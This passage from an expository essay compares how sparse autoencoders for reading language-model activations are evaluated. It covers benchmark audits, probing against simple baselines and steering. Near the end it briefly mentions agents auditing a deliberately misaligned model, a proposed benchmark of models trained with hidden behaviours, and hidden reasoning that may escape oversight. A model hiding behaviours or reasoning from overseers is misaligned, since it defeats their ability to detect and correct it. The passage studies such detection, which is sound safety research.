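| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the features for one class harms the classifier for that class and spares the others |

Most papers on new SAE designs had reported only the first of these, together with the number of active features. Loss recovered is

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

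where H_orig is the language model's normal loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ its loss when all the activations at that layer are set to zero. Zeroing a layer is so destructive that high scores are easy to get. If the three losses were 3.0, 3.1 and 13, the score would be 0.99, although the model would be giving the correct next word about a tenth less probability than before.

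The other measures often ranked the designs differently. At commonly used sparsity levels, Matryoshka SAEs had a worse tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity than TopK and Batch TopK SAEs, but they led on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The original design with a sparsity penalty had the worst loss recovered, but its widest versions, with more than 200 features active per token, were the best at predicting a concept from a single feature.

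Wider dictionaries reconstructed better and had features that were easier to describe. However, absorption got worse with width in every design, if only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. No level of sparsity was best on every measure, so *SAEBench* suggests 50 to 150 active features as a compromise. It advises against combining the measures into one score, since the weights would be arbitrary. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. The developers suspect that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work.

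### Whether the measures work

The newer SAE measures need testing themselves because their meaning is less obvious than that of a parser's F1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited five of the eight measures, along with a newer version of sparse probing. It repeated each measurement with different seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and checked some of the measures against the ground truth in synthetic data with 16,384 known features.

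SCR and TPP did badly as measures of SAE quality. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On the artificial data, Chanin built an SAE whose directions and activations were exactly right for the features it covered. At the standard setting, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR. With 500 features removed, SCR correlated at −0.64 with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led are therefore poor evidence, but this doesn't affect their lead on the other three.

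Even the better measures could rarely distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the versions more clearly than chance would. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from the newer version of sparse probing, and one came from RAVEL. The rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 across very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across these similar ones. If someone tests each version only once, the best score may well be due to the seed rather than the setting.

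Probe accuracy on the artificial data had the same main limitation as parsing accuracy. As with the sixteen grammars, models with nearly equal scores differed greatly in what they had learned. For almost every trained SAE, a probe using 16 of its features predicted single known features with more than 99 percent accuracy. But the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

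### Probing against simple baselines

The newer version of sparse probing, the most reliable measure in the audit, uses 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. The study is the closest equivalent in SAE research to the 2006 parser comparison, because it tests SAEs against methods that don't use them.

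For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B on the last token. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers directly on these activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a logistic regression on those. They then picked whichever method did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and measured its performance on separate test data. This prevents an SAE from winning only because someone tried hundreds of them and reported the one that did best by chance.

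With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score.

This result alone shouldn't count heavily against SAEs. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it can't add information, and a classifier with enough examples can find the relevant information in the activations directly. If SAE features match real concepts, they should help most when examples are scarce or unreliable, because they give the classifier fewer plausible directions to consider. Kantamneni and colleagues, who expected the same, reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

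SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language. Readable feature descriptions did help explain some of these failures. In the probe for detecting the phrase *living room*, one of the eight features responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and a probe with only the top one scored 0.024 higher on the altered texts than the probe with all eight. (The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) The gain was 0.052 on a second task, while a third seemed to need all eight features. Three tasks are too few to establish a general benefit.

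Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results in 2025. According to Chanin's summary, they found the same weakness on a safety-relevant probing task, and they announced in the title of their report that they were giving SAE research a lower priority.

### Steering and exploring data

Probing may be an unfair test of SAEs in one respect, because it starts from labelled examples of a concept somebody already has in mind. SAEs are attractive because they might reveal concepts nobody thought to label, or provide a direction for changing the model's behaviour without any labels.

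For steering, the comparisons so far mostly favour simpler methods. Chanin cites AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which SAEs steered models less well than prompting and also did worse than a direction computed by subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried an even simpler baseline, the language model's own neurons, which steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

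RAVEL measures a more precise kind of steering, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. In *SAEBench*, a method trained specifically for this task scored 0.87. A Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested on the same model scored about 0.71.

SAEs have done better in a few individual cases. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one study that used SAE features to find and remove bias in classifiers, and another in which removing features was the best way to stop a model writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data were scarce. They point out that each such study covers one example, and that the baselines vary in rigour. They also used SAEs to look for mislabelled examples and misleading cues in their datasets. The SAEs looked promising, but simple baselines built for the same tasks achieved similar results.

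If an SAE and a simple classifier both reveal that a dataset has bad labels, the SAE's finding is still correct, and the SAE may have helped researchers decide where to look. But the finding is no longer evidence that the SAE's categories are better than the alternatives.

Researchers disagree about the appropriate baseline. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers can now understand most neurons in large models directly, without training a dictionary. Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE features separated labelled concepts better than neurons did. Anyone who claims that an SAE helps with a task should therefore include neurons among the baselines.

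### How two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described the DeepMind team's wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by empirical feedback (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularize SAEs, announced a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning may reveal less. Another is that the team needs to investigate misbehaviour that has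 already happened, including cyber exploits against real systems.

The announcements show that two of the teams with the most SAE experience no longer want to wait for a full decomposition before asking whether a tool is useful. Neither announcement is evidence that SAE features are unreal, because a laboratory's priorities depend on deadlines and the available alternatives.

One newer tool for reading activations has been tested in a way that partly resembles parsing evaluation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents outperformed baselines and could succeed even without access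 to the model's training data.

### What a fair counterpart to parsing accuracy would require

SAEs don't yet have an equivalent of parsing accuracy. One reason is that a parser relies on its grammar's subcategories, but a language model doesn't need its SAE. Without subcategories, Petrov and colleagues' F1 falls from about 90 to the low 60s, while a language model usually predicts text slightly better without an SAE. Another reason is that the subcategories were meant to improve parsing, which parsing accuracy measures directly. People want SAEs for several purposes, and a dictionary that suits one may not suit another.

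The 113 probing tasks come closest to a general test. They have held-out data and strong baselines, and the score doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret the features. But they cover only concepts people have already labelled, where an SAE can add the least.

Auditing would be a better test of discovery. One group could train a set of language models with hidden behaviours and hold some back until the end. Identical AI agents would then investigate the models with the same amount of computing time, some using SAE features and others using neurons, simple classifiers, or only conversation with the model. The score would be the share of hidden behaviours the agents identified, minus a penalty for reporting behaviours the models don't have. A readable description would raise the score only if it led to the right answer, and a convincing but wrong one would lower it.

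Such a test should also include a group of agents given SAE features with shuffled descriptions. If those agents did just as well, the descriptions would not explain the success. Researchers should also repeat the test with SAEs trained from several seeds, so that one lucky run does not decide the result.
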